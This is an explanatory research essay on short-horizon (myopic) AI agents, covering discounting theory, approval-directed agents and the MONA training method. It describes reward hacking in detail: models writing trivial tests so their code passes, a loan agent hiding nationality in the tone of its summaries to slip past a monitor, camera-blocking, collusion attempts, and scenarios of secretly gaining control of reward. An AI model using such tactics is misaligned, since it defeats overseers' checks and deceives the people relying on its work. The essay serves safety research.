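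The remedy failed in a simulation of news recommendation, where the articles the system promoted changed both what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the system's predictions more accurate, but also changed users' interests faster and further. Among systems with less than 60% accuracy, this training caused less change than ordinary training did, and only the more accurate systems appeared to exploit their influence on users.

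These experiments show that setting γ = 0 in the training algorithm does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. None of the learners needed to plan or represent the future to act far-sightedly. But the learners were very small, and the environments were built to include an incentive for far-sighted behaviour, so the results don't show how often it occurs elsewhere.

### Myopic training and myopic thinking

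A more capable system might have long-term goals of its own even if it is trained only on short-term reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls this myopic training and distinguishes it from myopic cognition, in which the agent itself reasons only about the short term. Myopic training may produce myopic cognition, but it doesn't have to.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. If training lasts from January to July, this period can't exceed six months, because no update responds to anything that happens after July. But training could still produce a model that cares about the next century, as long as this concern doesn't lower its reward during those six months.

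Language models can be myopic in some senses but not others. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that models like GPT think about the future while predicting text, and that their training improves accuracy over a whole sequence of words, not just the next one. They aren't myopic in either of these respects. But their training doesn't account for the consequences of what they write, because nothing a model writes can change the text it has to predict. This stops being true once developers train models on text that AI systems have written.

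Some evidence suggests that trained models respond to whatever gives them reward. Researchers at OpenAI examined several stages of a capabilities-focused training run of its o3 model that included no safety training. They tested what the model did when the preferences of the grader, which scores its work, conflicted with those of users or developers on neutral matters of coding style. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences. The results don't show how far ahead the model looked for the grader's approval.

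*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a 2026 LessWrong post, mainly considers an AI that wants reward only in the current episode and one that wants reward for every copy that shares its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Text about AI often treats all copies of a model as one individual, and training on that text may push a model towards the broader goal before reinforcement learning begins.

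Reinforcement learning can discourage a model from caring about all episodes if episodes affect one another. Suppose developers reward a model in a separate episode for confessing how it cheated in the last one. A model that cares about all episodes may not confess, because the developers might then fix the flaw it exploited. It then scores worse on the confession, and training weakens its broader goal. The model may instead learn to confess during training to preserve this goal, which the post calls goal-guarding.

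The post tentatively estimates that a near-future AI of these kinds has a 55% chance of being a current-episode reward-seeker, a 25% chance of being a reward-seeker that guards a broader goal, and a 20% chance of being one that has a broader goal but doesn't guard it. These are one analysis's judgements, but they imply a 45% chance that such an AI would have a goal extending beyond the episode.

This seems to conflict with the results of Krueger and colleagues, where contact between steps encouraged foresight instead of suppressing it. A later comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests an explanation. Training that reinforces each action for its own reward discourages giving up immediate reward for later reward, but selection between whole learners can favour doing so, because the learner that made the sacrifice is often still there to benefit. Developers who want short-sighted agents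 therefore have to consider how they choose between models as well as how they train each one.

### What must a myopic objective leave out?

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes horizons with a function f_n(i), the weight that the agent's nth decision gives to the ith reward. In the strictest kind of myopia, f_n(i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise, so each decision counts only its own reward. More generally, Demski suggests calling an agent myopic if its decisions don't share a common set of weights. A moving window is myopic in this sense because its weights shift from one decision to the next, but geometric discounting isn't.

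Demski notes that even the strictest version allows an agent to manipulate the world through self-fulfilling prophecies. In an invented example, an agent earns 1 unit of reward for correctly forecasting whether a bank will survive the month. Predicting survival would be right 90% of the time, but predicting collapse would be right 99% of the time because customers would respond by withdrawing their money. An agent that counts only this reward therefore predicts collapse. Shortening its horizon further can't prevent this, because the agent isn't giving up reward now to get more later.

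AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger concludes that what an objective is about matters as well as its time horizon. He distinguishes objectives about the state of the world, the agent's own experience, and the agent's output. Objectives about the world easily lead back to long-term planning. An agent with an objective about its own experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself. Hubinger therefore wants an objective that depends only on the output itself, not on the output's effects. He accepts that self-fulfilling prophecies would still be possible, but worries less about them if nothing in the agent is choosing between them for a hidden purpose.

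Demski objects that one can rewrite any goal about the world as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output according to its expected results. Hubinger agrees, and adds that the score must not be calculated from those results. "Output" also has to mean the mathematical result of the agent's program. If it meant the contents of certain memory cells, the agent would have a reason to control those cells, much as in BoMAI's memory-cell problem.

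By this standard, neither BoMAI nor an AIXI with a one-step horizon is myopic enough, because both choose actions by predicting the rewards that will follow. A program that tries to imitate a particular person's writing comes closer to meeting it, provided that it judges its text by how well it matches what that person would have written and not by how anyone will react to it.

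## How much capability does a short horizon cost?

A short horizon doesn't reduce an agent's capability if its actions don't affect later rewards. Hutter shows this for an agent that predicts a sequence of bits in an environment it already knows. The agent makes the same predictions whether it maximizes the next reward or the sum of all future rewards, because its predictions don't affect the bits that follow. He adds that a one-step horizon definitely isn't enough for more complicated problems.

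An agent that plans perfectly over ten steps loses nothing by its own weights, but it may lose value by the weights of its owners, who care about the longer run. From here on, γ_t denotes the owners' weights, and the loss is the value, under those weights, that the agent misses by planning only h steps ahead.

### An upper limit on the loss

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss from following the best h-step plan is at most the share of the weight that lies beyond the plan. The proof takes three lines:

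```
V(P)    = value of plan P, counting every step from t onwards
V_h(P)  = the part of that value that comes from the first h steps
A       = best plan overall,   B = best h-step plan

V(A)    ≤  V_h(A) + Γ_(t+h)/Γ_t    later rewards are at most 1
V_h(A)  ≤  V_h(B)                  B is the best plan for the first h steps
V_h(B)  ≤  V(B)                    later rewards are at least 0

So  V(A) − V(B)  ≤  Γ_(t+h)/Γ_t,  which is γ^h under geometric discounting.
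```

For γ = 0.999, the limit on the loss is 0.90 at h = 100, 0.37 at h = 1,000 and 0.007 at h = 5,000. An agent that plans one time-scale (1,000 steps) ahead could therefore still suffer a serious loss, but planning five time-scales ahead rules that out.

The loss can reach this limit. Suppose the first h rewards are 0 whatever the agent does, but its first action determines whether the later rewards are all 1 or all 0. An h-step planner assigns the same value to every first action, so it may choose a wrong one and lose exactly γ^h.

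### Replanning at every step

An agent with a moving window doesn't follow one plan for h steps. It takes the first step of its plan, moves the window forward and plans again. One might expect a small error at each step to add up to a large one, but it doesn't if the agent uses its owners' discount weights inside the window:

```
W_h = most discounted reward the agent can expect from its next h steps

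W_h(now)  =  E[ r + γ · W_(h−1)(next) ]    it takes the first step of its best plan
          ≤  E[ r + γ · W_h(next) ]        counting one more step can't lower the total
```

The same inequality holds at every later step. Chaining these inequalities shows that the agent can expect to collect at least W_h in the long run, which is the full amount expected from the original plan. The limit of γ^h therefore still holds.

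It fails if the agent gives every step in its window the same weight. In an invented example, an agent can sign one contract in its life, which pays a fixed wage for 4,999 steps. The wage is 0.99 per step if the agent signs at once and rises towards 1 the longer it waits. The agent's window is 5,000 equally weighted steps, so the whole contract still fits if it signs one step later, at a slightly higher wage. It therefore puts off signing at every step and never earns anything. Under its owners' weights (γ = 0.999), signing at once would have been worth about 0.98. With those weights and the same window, the agent would have signed within a few steps.

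The hyperbolic discounter that Lamont and colleagues tested procrastinated in this way, so it earned exactly as much reward as an agent that never planned to go for the large reward.

### How large the loss can be

Suppose an agent can choose between two jobs. One pays 0.1 per step. The other pays nothing for 50 steps and then 1 for every step after that. Over 1,000 steps, a farsighted agent takes the second job and earns 950. An agent with a moving window of 55 equally weighted steps expects 5.5 from the first job and 5 from the second, so it takes the first at every step and earns 100.

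This agent's window includes only five steps of the better wage, which is too few for it to take the better job. Extending the window by one step, to 56, would make the comparison 5.6 against 6 and raise the agent's earnings from 100 to 950. A geometric discounter takes the better job if γ^50 is more than 0.1, which requires a time-scale of only about 22 steps.

Experiments by Lamont and colleagues found a similar jump. Their agent earned about 42 times as much at γ = 0.6 as at γ = 0.4, and because it already knew its environment, none of the difference came from a failure to learn. With a horizon that lengthened with age, it earned a little under half of the best total. Search depth also mattered, because a planner that searched fewer than seven steps ahead would have missed the large reward at any γ.

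Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, prove that the loss from a fixed lookahead can be arbitrarily large when an agent is choosing experiments. Their agent has to find the value of a hidden bit to a given level of confidence, as cheaply as possible. It has three kinds of action:

- A weak probe costs 1 and is always available. It reports the right value with probability (1+s)/2, where s is small.
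- A chain of d+1 construction steps, such as building an instrument, reveals nothing about the bit.
- A precise probe costs 1 and always reports the right value, but it becomes available only when the chain is complete.

The planner scores each action by the information it can bring within d steps. The chain is one step too long, so the first construction step looks like a penalty that brings no information. The weak probe brings a little information, so the planner always prefers it. With d = 5 and a penalty of 1 per construction step, building everything and using the precise probe incurs a total penalty of 7. If the weak probe is right 51% of the time, reaching 99% confidence with it takes about 5,600 probes, and halving its edge over chance roughly quadruples that number.

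Occasional random actions don't solve the problem in general, because the environment can also contain many useless things to build. If the weak probe has a hidden flaw that repetition can't average out, the planner may never reach its goal.

In a simulated test with a chain of two construction steps, a planner that maximized the information from its next action built nothing and failed in all 100 worlds. Hassoon and Dredze's own planner succeeded in all 100, at an average cost of 9.2 from a budget of 30. It did this without searching further ahead, by adding an estimate of what the missing tools will cost. The estimate gives credit for progress towards a tool before the tool is useful.

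For every fixed lookahead, the theorem says there is some problem that defeats the planner, but a planner that looks one step past the end of that problem's chain solves it. Hassoon and Dredze chose their examples to expose the failure, and they don't claim that real research often looks like this. The theorem is about agents that seek information, but a reward maximizer with a hard horizon also fails to value any tool it can't finish and use within that horizon.

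Their remedy is awkward for anyone who wants a short horizon for safety, because it gives the agent a reason to acquire capabilities for use beyond its horizon. The short horizon was meant to remove such reasons. Their planner does limit this incentive to capabilities that its current question requires.

### Effects on learning

AIXI plans with a mixture of possible environments, so the limit of γ^h applies to its value averaged over its beliefs. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence adds up an agent's value in all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones, and Leike shows that this sum equals the agent's value in the mixture. At γ = 0.999, cutting AIXI's planning to 5,000 steps therefore lowers its score on this measure by at most 0.007.

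In the agent's actual environment, the loss can exceed the limit. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and believes a new method has a 1 in 800 chance of raising this to 1. Trying the method takes one step without reward. With γ = 0.999 and no cut-off, the agent tries it. With a window of 1,000 steps, it doesn't, because the window covers only 63% of the total discount weight. Averaged over the agent's beliefs, the loss from not trying is about 0.0001. If the method does work, the loss is about 0.5, which is above the limit of 0.37.

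Cohen's argument that a myopic agent might not test where its reward comes from therefore also applies to useful experiments. An agent that won't risk half a unit of reward on an unlikely route to tampering also won't risk it on testing a new drug that is equally unlikely to work and would yield the same reward if it did.

An agent whose horizon stays bounded may never learn to act optimally. Hutter proved that an agent like AIXI becomes optimal in the long run in a class of finite environments without traps if its effective horizon grows without limit. Exploring such an environment to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, so exploration takes up a smaller share of the horizon as the horizon grows. Leike notes that the result fails if the effective horizon is bounded, as it is for any fixed γ. The agent may then start with a strong belief that leaving its routine would be disastrous,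 and never expect enough benefit from testing that belief to do so.

But a longer horizon doesn't guarantee enough exploration in every environment. Leike recounts a theorem of Orseau's about agents that plan perfectly over a mixture of all computable environments. For any discount function, there are environments in which these agents eventually decide that their current behavior is good enough and stop exploring. If the environment then changes, they can miss half of the achievable value forever.

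### The indifference prior

One of Leike's theorems applies only to agents with a final step, after which reward does not count (Γ_m = 0 for some m). For any such agent, some choice of starting weights makes every policy optimal. Leike calls this choice the indifference prior.

When there are two possible actions, the construction starts each program in the mixture with a string of m−1 bits, one for each step that matters. Where the bit is 1, the program swaps the agent's two actions before passing them to the simulated world. All strings have the same weight, so the agent considers it equally likely that an action will have its own effect or the other action's effect. Experience doesn't help the agent predict the next swap, because every step has a fresh bit. Both actions therefore look equally good until the end, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

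This can't happen to an agent that cares about all later steps, because the string runs out at step m and actions have their normal effects again. It also can't happen to an agent with a moving window once the window reaches past step m. Someone would also have to build the prior for a particular m, and it stops working if the designer lengthens the agent's lifetime without changing the prior. The theorem shows that a finite lifetime removes a protection against very bad priors, but it doesn't show how a short-lived agent would do with a reasonable prior.

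Longer-lived agents are vulnerable to bad priors too. For any computable policy, Leike describes a prior that makes AIXI follow it by assigning high probability to zero reward forever if AIXI deviates. At any horizon, AIXI keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than some small amount of reward from doing so. If the horizon has a final step, the designer of the prior can set this threshold low enough that AIXI never deviates while reward still counts.

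### Hutter's objection to a built-in limit

Hutter wanted AIXI to work on any problem without adjustment, but someone has to choose its horizon or the time-scale set by its discount factor. A horizon that grows with the agent's age avoids this choice, and Hutter thought it might serve every practical need. He was still uncomfortable on theoretical grounds with "such a limitation in the horizon from the very beginning".

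He preferred to give step k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number k. Under this rule, a distant step with a short description, such as step 10^100, has far more weight than most of its neighbours. The effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. People who wanted a less patient agent could make the rewards themselves shrink over time.

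Removing the limit doesn't work either, because the agent in Hutter's holiday example then works forever. Maximizing the average reward over an infinite future has the opposite fault, since the agent can waste the first million steps without lowering its score.

Hutter suggested that the choice of horizon might matter little as long as it is simple and large enough, such as 2^(2^16) steps, a number with 19,729 digits. His objection is about generality and doesn't consider safety. It hardly applies to a designer who wants an agent for one kind of task and knows how long that task takes.

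### When a shorter horizon does better

A planner with an inaccurate model can do better by looking less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* for agents that estimate a model from limited data and then plan as if it were true. With a longer horizon, more policies are optimal under some possible model, so the planner has more ways to fit the noise in its data. Shortening the horizon reduces this overfitting, much as choosing a simpler curve does when fitting data points.

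The two jobs from earlier show how errors build up with distance. Suppose the agent's model predicts the better wage after 50 steps, but each of those steps has a 5% chance of an event that the model leaves out and that permanently prevents the wage. An agent that pursues the better wage then receives it only 7.7% of the time. The farsighted agent follows its model's prediction and earns 73 on average over 1,000 steps, while the agent with a 55-step window still earns 100. If the chance were 1% per step, the farsighted agent would earn about 575.

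AIXI averages over many possible environments, weighted by their probability, so a low chance of success already lowers the value it gives a distant reward. By its own beliefs, it can never gain from ignoring part of the future that its owners care about. A shorter horizon helps agents that treat a rough model as certain, as most agents that people can build do to some extent.

Short horizons also make learning quicker. Leike cites an upper bound on the number of steps at which a certain learning algorithm falls noticeably short of the optimum in finite, fully observable environments. The bound grows with the cube of the time-scale. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 makes the time-scale ten times longer, which multiplies the bound by 1,000.

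Exploration also takes longer with a longer horizon. Leike describes environments in which a better source of reward may open up at any time at the end of a corridor as long as the agent's effective horizon. To stay close to optimal, the agent has to keep walking the whole corridor to check. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, each trip takes 459 steps. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, the trips take up a fixed share of its life. Lattimore proved that in this case no deterministic policy can learn to perform optimally even on average across all computable environments.

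### Is there a horizon that is both useful and safe?

BoMAI eventually performs at least as well as its human mentor while considering only the current episode's reward, so an agent can do some valuable work with a short horizon. For work that takes longer, a designer would want a horizon long enough for useful projects but too short for dangerous ones.

A horizon can't distinguish useful plans from dangerous ones directly. It sorts plans by how long they take, how much reward they give up and how much they bring in. Suppose an agent could spend 1,000 steps either improving a chemical process or secretly gaining control of the reward. If both plans give up the same reward, have the same chance of success and bring in the same reward afterwards, the agent is indifferent between them whatever its horizon. A horizon can rule out the dangerous plans and keep the useful ones only if the dangerous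 ones happen to take longer, give up more reward or bring in less.

To see how wide the range might be, consider an agent that earns a reward of 0.5 per step from ordinary work. A useful project gives no reward for 100 steps and then gives 0.8 per step. The dangerous plan is the part-time plan described earlier, in which the agent gives up 0.01 per step while it prepares and then earns 1 per step. Both plans are certain to succeed, and the table compares each with ordinary work.

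| Time needed to gain control (steps) | Time-scales that allow only the useful project | Hard horizons that allow only the useful project |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 213 to 2,544 | 267 to 10,200 |
| 1,000 | 213 to 255 | 267 to 1,020 |
| 800 | none | 267 to 816 |
| 500 | none | 267 to 510 |
| 250 | none | none |

The range of time-scales narrows as the agent needs less time to gain control. It becomes empty much sooner for a geometric discounter, because such an agent still gives a small weight to distant rewards. If secret preparation reduced the agent's reward by only 0.0001 per step, the range would already be empty when gaining control took 1,000 steps.

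Success at the useful project would widen the range a little, because the agent would then earn 0.8 per step and have less to gain from control. With 1,000 steps of preparation, the upper limit on its time-scale would rise from 255 to 329.

A more capable agent may also finish useful projects sooner. If it did everything ten times as fast, the project would take 10 steps and gaining control would take 100 instead of 1,000. Suitable time-scales would then run from about 22 to 26. Every time-scale that was suitable before would be far too long, so the designer would have to keep shortening the horizon as the agent improved. Some useful work can't speed up, though. A clinical trial takes as long as the patients take to recover, however capable the agent that designed it. Gaining control may also involve slow steps, such as constructing buildings, but a designer can't assume the agent will need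 them.

In his Hear This Idea interview, Cohen said he was "a bit nervous" about people pushing the boundary of how farsighted they are willing to make their agents.

The examples in this section give two reasons to share his unease. First, extending the horizon can greatly increase the agent's reward. A developer whose agent's reward rose from 100 to 950 with one more step of foresight would be tempted to add another. Second, the danger can appear just as suddenly. When the agent in the table's second row needs 1,000 steps to prepare, it does nothing to gain control with a hard horizon of 1,020 steps but starts preparing at once with 1,021. A developer who lengthened the horizon gradually and watched for trouble might therefore see none until the agent was already preparing. It would be safer to keep the horizon short and have people reward the agent now for what they expect its actions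 to achieve later, provided that they can judge this well enough.

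## Can humans supply the foresight that a short-horizon agent lacks?

Suppose an agent counts only its next reward, and a person sets that reward by judging how useful each action will be in the long run. The agent could then work on a ten-year project one step at a time without giving weight to later rewards. Paul Christiano proposed agents much like this in 2014 and called them approval-directed.

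In his description, an agent named Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, he makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, even if better ones exist. Arthur acts on an idea only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good his decisions can be.

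Christiano accepts this limit because he expects approval-directed agents to fail more gently. If Hugh is too apathetic to look closely at the options, Arthur will do sloppy work. But an agent with a mistaken long-term goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might fix it.

Hugh's ratings still have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gave a detour a rating of, say, 0.995 whether or not the bridge was sound, Arthur would take the detour.

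### Who has to do the predicting?

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued against training agents on immediate approval, and fellow researcher Rohin Shah defended it in the discussion that followed. Ngo's practical objection is that the overseer has to do work that ordinary training leaves to the agent. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can give it a reward of 0 for now and wait for the reply, but an approving overseer has to decide at once whether the email was good. Similarly, the developers of the Go program AlphaGo only had to reward it for winning. Ngo thinks that having to understand the merit of each move first would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

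Shah replied that someone has to predict the long-term effects anyway, because nobody can wait a century to reward an action. By default the agent would make those predictions, and people can't yet trust an agent to choose what they would consider good. Ngo agreed that very long projects require prediction under either method, but he expects many consequences to become clear within minutes.

Ngo also argued that approval and reward are interchangeable in principle. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. One can then construct a reward function R for which a far-sighted agent makes the same choices:

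```
R(s, a, s′)  =  M(s, a)  −  γ · (highest approval available in s′)

Discounted total, if the agent takes the most approved action from s′ onwards:

M(s, a) − γ·M(s′, a′) + γ·M(s′, a′) − γ²·M(s″, a″) + γ²·M(s″, a″) − …  =  M(s, a)
```

Each subtracted term cancels against the approval at the next step, so the far-sighted agent also picks the action with the highest M. Shah accepted this but saw no reason to make the conversion, since the overseer has already worked out which actions lead to good results and the agent would have to work it out again. Alex Turner objected that little can be inferred about danger from the equivalence. Every policy, even one that acts at random, is optimal for some reward function, and nobody expects random behaviour to gain power.

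The equivalence also fails if the agent can interfere with its training, as Ngo acknowledged. If tampering were possible only in certain states, a far-sighted agent would steer towards those states to raise its own signal, while a one-step agent would tamper only if it happened to be in one of them. Ngo thought this mattered little in practice, because a learner is unlikely to discover tampering by accident. But AIXI doesn't have to discover it by accident, because it can predict the effects of tampering before trying it.

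### Are mistakes in approval less dangerous?

Shah's main argument for approval is that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophe the best plan, whereas a small error in approval probably won't. His example is an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles for points. A person who rated each action would not have approved of the circling.

Ngo imagined a supervisor who approves of whatever she expects to bring in more berries. Power helps with collecting berries, so she would approve of actions that gain power. Shah answered that she would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo replied that if she noticed this, she could just as well penalize it in a reward function.

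The disagreement is largely about whether an overseer's mistakes are independent. Suppose a dangerous plan takes ten steps, and the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each one. If her mistakes are independent, she has a one in ten billion chance of approving the whole plan. If they all come from one mistaken belief about where the plan leads, the chance is 10%. Turner expected many partly independent judgements to stand in the way of a dangerous policy. Ngo didn't, because the overseer rates every step by the same forecast of where it will lead.

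Shah suggested that the human overseer could watch a whole run before rating the actions in it. According to Ngo, this brings back the incentive for long manipulative plans, because if the first n actions trick her into thinking that the final state is wonderful, she will approve of all n.

Ngo also doubts that an overseer's foresight can be good enough to train a capable agent but too rough to expose her to manipulation. She has to predict the agent's later work in detail to approve of the right nuts and bolts for a rocket months in advance. Persuasion usually requires less accurate predictions than engineering does, so an overseer who can foresee the rocket can probably also foresee, and be swayed by, the propaganda in the earlier novel example.

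By the end of their discussion, Ngo and Shah both thought they mainly disagreed about whether people can rate an action without estimating its consequences. Shah had in mind an overseer more capable than the agent, such as a person working with many AI assistants or a judge who hears two AI systems debate. He conceded that an overseer training a more capable agent would probably have to focus on consequences. Ngo's case is therefore stronger for an agent like AIXI, which no human overseer could match.

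### How MONA works

Shah later became the senior author of *MONA*, which turns the idea into a training method. The objective has two parts:

```
Ordinary training:             r(now) + expected later rewards
Ordinary training with γ = 0:  r(now)
MONA:                          r_I(now) + r_A(now)

r_I = immediate reward from the task
r_A = overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects
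```

Training with γ = 0 ignores an action's later consequences, so MONA has an overseer forecast them. The agent first acts through whole episodes as usual. The developers then split the record into single steps and add the overseer's approval to each step's reward. The training algorithm adjusts each action using only that step's total. The overseer can take as long as she likes and even commission research, but she must not base her approval on what the action actually led to.

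In the last section's example, an agent with γ = 0 takes the job that pays 0.1 per step over the one that pays nothing for 50 steps and 1 per step afterwards. If the overseer correctly adds each job's later earnings over 1,000 steps to its immediate reward (99.9 for the first job and 950 for the second), the same agent takes the second job.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the approval equals the later reward that the best policy would earn, the one-step choice is optimal for the whole episode. If it equals what a human expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Forecasting errors add up, though. If each approval is off by at most 0.01, the agent may choose an action up to 0.02 worse than the best one at each step, and could lose a whole unit of reward over 50 steps.

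### What the theorem guarantees

The safety argument uses causal influence diagrams, the arrow diagrams from Everitt and colleagues' analysis of reward tampering. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it could get more of what it maximizes by controlling that variable directly. For a single decision, the diagram allows this incentive if and only if the variable lies on a path from the action to a reward that counts. These are the paths from an action a_i, where s_i is the state it affects immediately:

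```
Ordinary training
  a_i → s_i → r_i                             counted
  a_i → s_i → s_(i+1) → … → s_T → r_T         counted

MONA
  a_i → s_i → r_I and r_A                     counted
  a_i → s_i → s_(i+1) → … → s_T → r_T         not counted
```

Under ordinary training, every later state lies on a path to a reward in the agent's objective, so the agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. Under MONA, it has a control incentive over only the current state, reward and approval. It could still know how to set up a profitable trick ten steps ahead, but its objective gives it no reason to do so unless the set-up also looks good to the overseer now.

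The proof depends on there being no arrow from s_(i+1) to r_A. If the overseer waits to see s_(i+1) before she gives her approval, a path runs from the action through that state to r_A, and the agent again has an incentive to control that state.

Even without an incentive to cause harm, an agent may do so by accident because each step happens to look good on its own. Farquhar and colleagues also give an example where planning further ahead makes an agent do worse. The agent gets a reward of 91 when it plans one step ahead, but planning two steps ahead leads it down another path, where it gets −91.

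### Writing tests and judging loans

Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary training on multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward from an undesired strategy that requires coordinating at least two steps. In the first two experiments, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash took two steps per episode, and both methods used the same rewards. Unlike MONA, ordinary training let the reward for the second step influence the first step as well.

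In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten runs per method.

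After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and repeated the same test ten times, using a list already in order. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither agent had written.

Farquhar and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Gemini was already good at such problems, and they wanted to leave room for improvement. They think the prompt subtly affected what the model tried during training.

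In the loan task, the model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The data were deliberately biased so that the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, but this decision matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

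The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, though it also hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described the finances favourably if she was Welsh and warned of "very little disposable income" if she was English. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply and the MONA agent's didn't.

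The monitor didn't cause the agent's secrecy. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

MONA lost as much as 0.6 of the measured reward per loan, but that reward came only from using nationality. In both experiments, MONA mostly lost reward that its designers didn't want the agent to earn. A task with an accurate reward would be a harder test, because losing reward there would mean doing the task worse.

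### Pushing boxes past a camera

The third experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole, so the intended result was a single box in the hole. The agent could get both boxes into the hole and nearly double its reward by pushing one box in front of the camera.

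The agent planned perfectly over a chosen number of steps. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, it pushed in one box as intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. With inaccurate approval, a one-step agent often failed to finish the task, but agents with some longer horizons performed well without cheating. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to finish. In a version where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons were safe, which fits the earlier finding that a safe horizon depends on how long the dangerous plan takes.

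Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on this task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from their published data:

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

MONA worked even on a network that initially cheated every time. The network unlearned the trick and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a fresh network needed. MONA can therefore remove the trick from an agent that already uses it, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

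But the approval in this experiment came from a program that had already found the best way to do the task as intended. The result shows that a one-step agent can use good foresight, but not whether people can supply it for tasks they don't know how to do.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a failed experiment in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to take turns winning auctions at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, such as hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but always went back to bidding up to their limits. MONA led to the same behaviour, so there was no cheating for it to prevent.

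### Letting outcomes back in

An overseer who finds it hard to predict an action's consequences will be tempted to observe them instead. In a variation on the loan task, the experimenters had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone again, and the copy used this signal without recognizing it as nationality. This happened even though the copy had no plan of its own, because the approval now depended on the result of the copy's decision.

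Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to set the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table gives the main drawback of each.

| How the overseer sets the approval | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Judges whether the action would help her finish the task herself | the agent can use only plans that she could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | the agent can learn only strategies whose value she can see |
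| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | the forecaster may correctly predict a high reward that comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task and uses the reward she gets | the action can nudge her into completing a trick without noticing |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | rewards any trick that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task for real | the same as ordinary training |

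They expect the second option to be right in many cases and used it in the main language-model experiments. The third option exposes a problem with Shah's hope for more capable overseers. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward without telling the overseer why.

Heath tried replacing the exact approval in the box-pushing task with a learned one. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to lead to intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to lead to cheating, and approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. He acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little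 opportunity to cheat. The second classifier also needs examples of cheating for training, whereas MONA is supposed to work when overseers can't recognize cheating.

### What the overseer can't see

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit within a single step. In the coding task, the agent could have written a program that looked up the expected answer to each test. An agent can also flatter the overseer or describe its action misleadingly, and by the theorem, it has an incentive to control her approval. If she asks the agent to explain why its action is good, she may foresee more, but she also gives it another chance to mislead her.

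The overseer's foresight also limits what the agent can learn. In its Go match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved of it, so Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty producing it. An agent trained with MONA can still surpass its overseer, since she only has to recognize a good action, not think of it herself.

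The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for today's systems, arguing that people can still detect and correct most of their reward hacking. It predicts that the method will become useful when monitoring fails. Suppose an agent earns money by sending out malicious code, and its developers penalize it whenever a scanner detects the code. Ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing by compressing the code if the overseer sees no benefit in compression, even if she has never thought about the scanner.

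### From trained agents to ideal ones

The planning agents in the box-pushing task are the best evidence about ideal agents, because they plan perfectly in a world they know, as AIμ does. The language-model experiments are less direct evidence. When ordinary training produces cheating, it shows that cheating brought more reward and that even a fairly weak learner could find it. The absence of cheating shows much less, because training can fail to settle on a strategy that brings more reward. In the auctions, it never settled on collusion, even though collusion raised both agents' rewards when they tried it.

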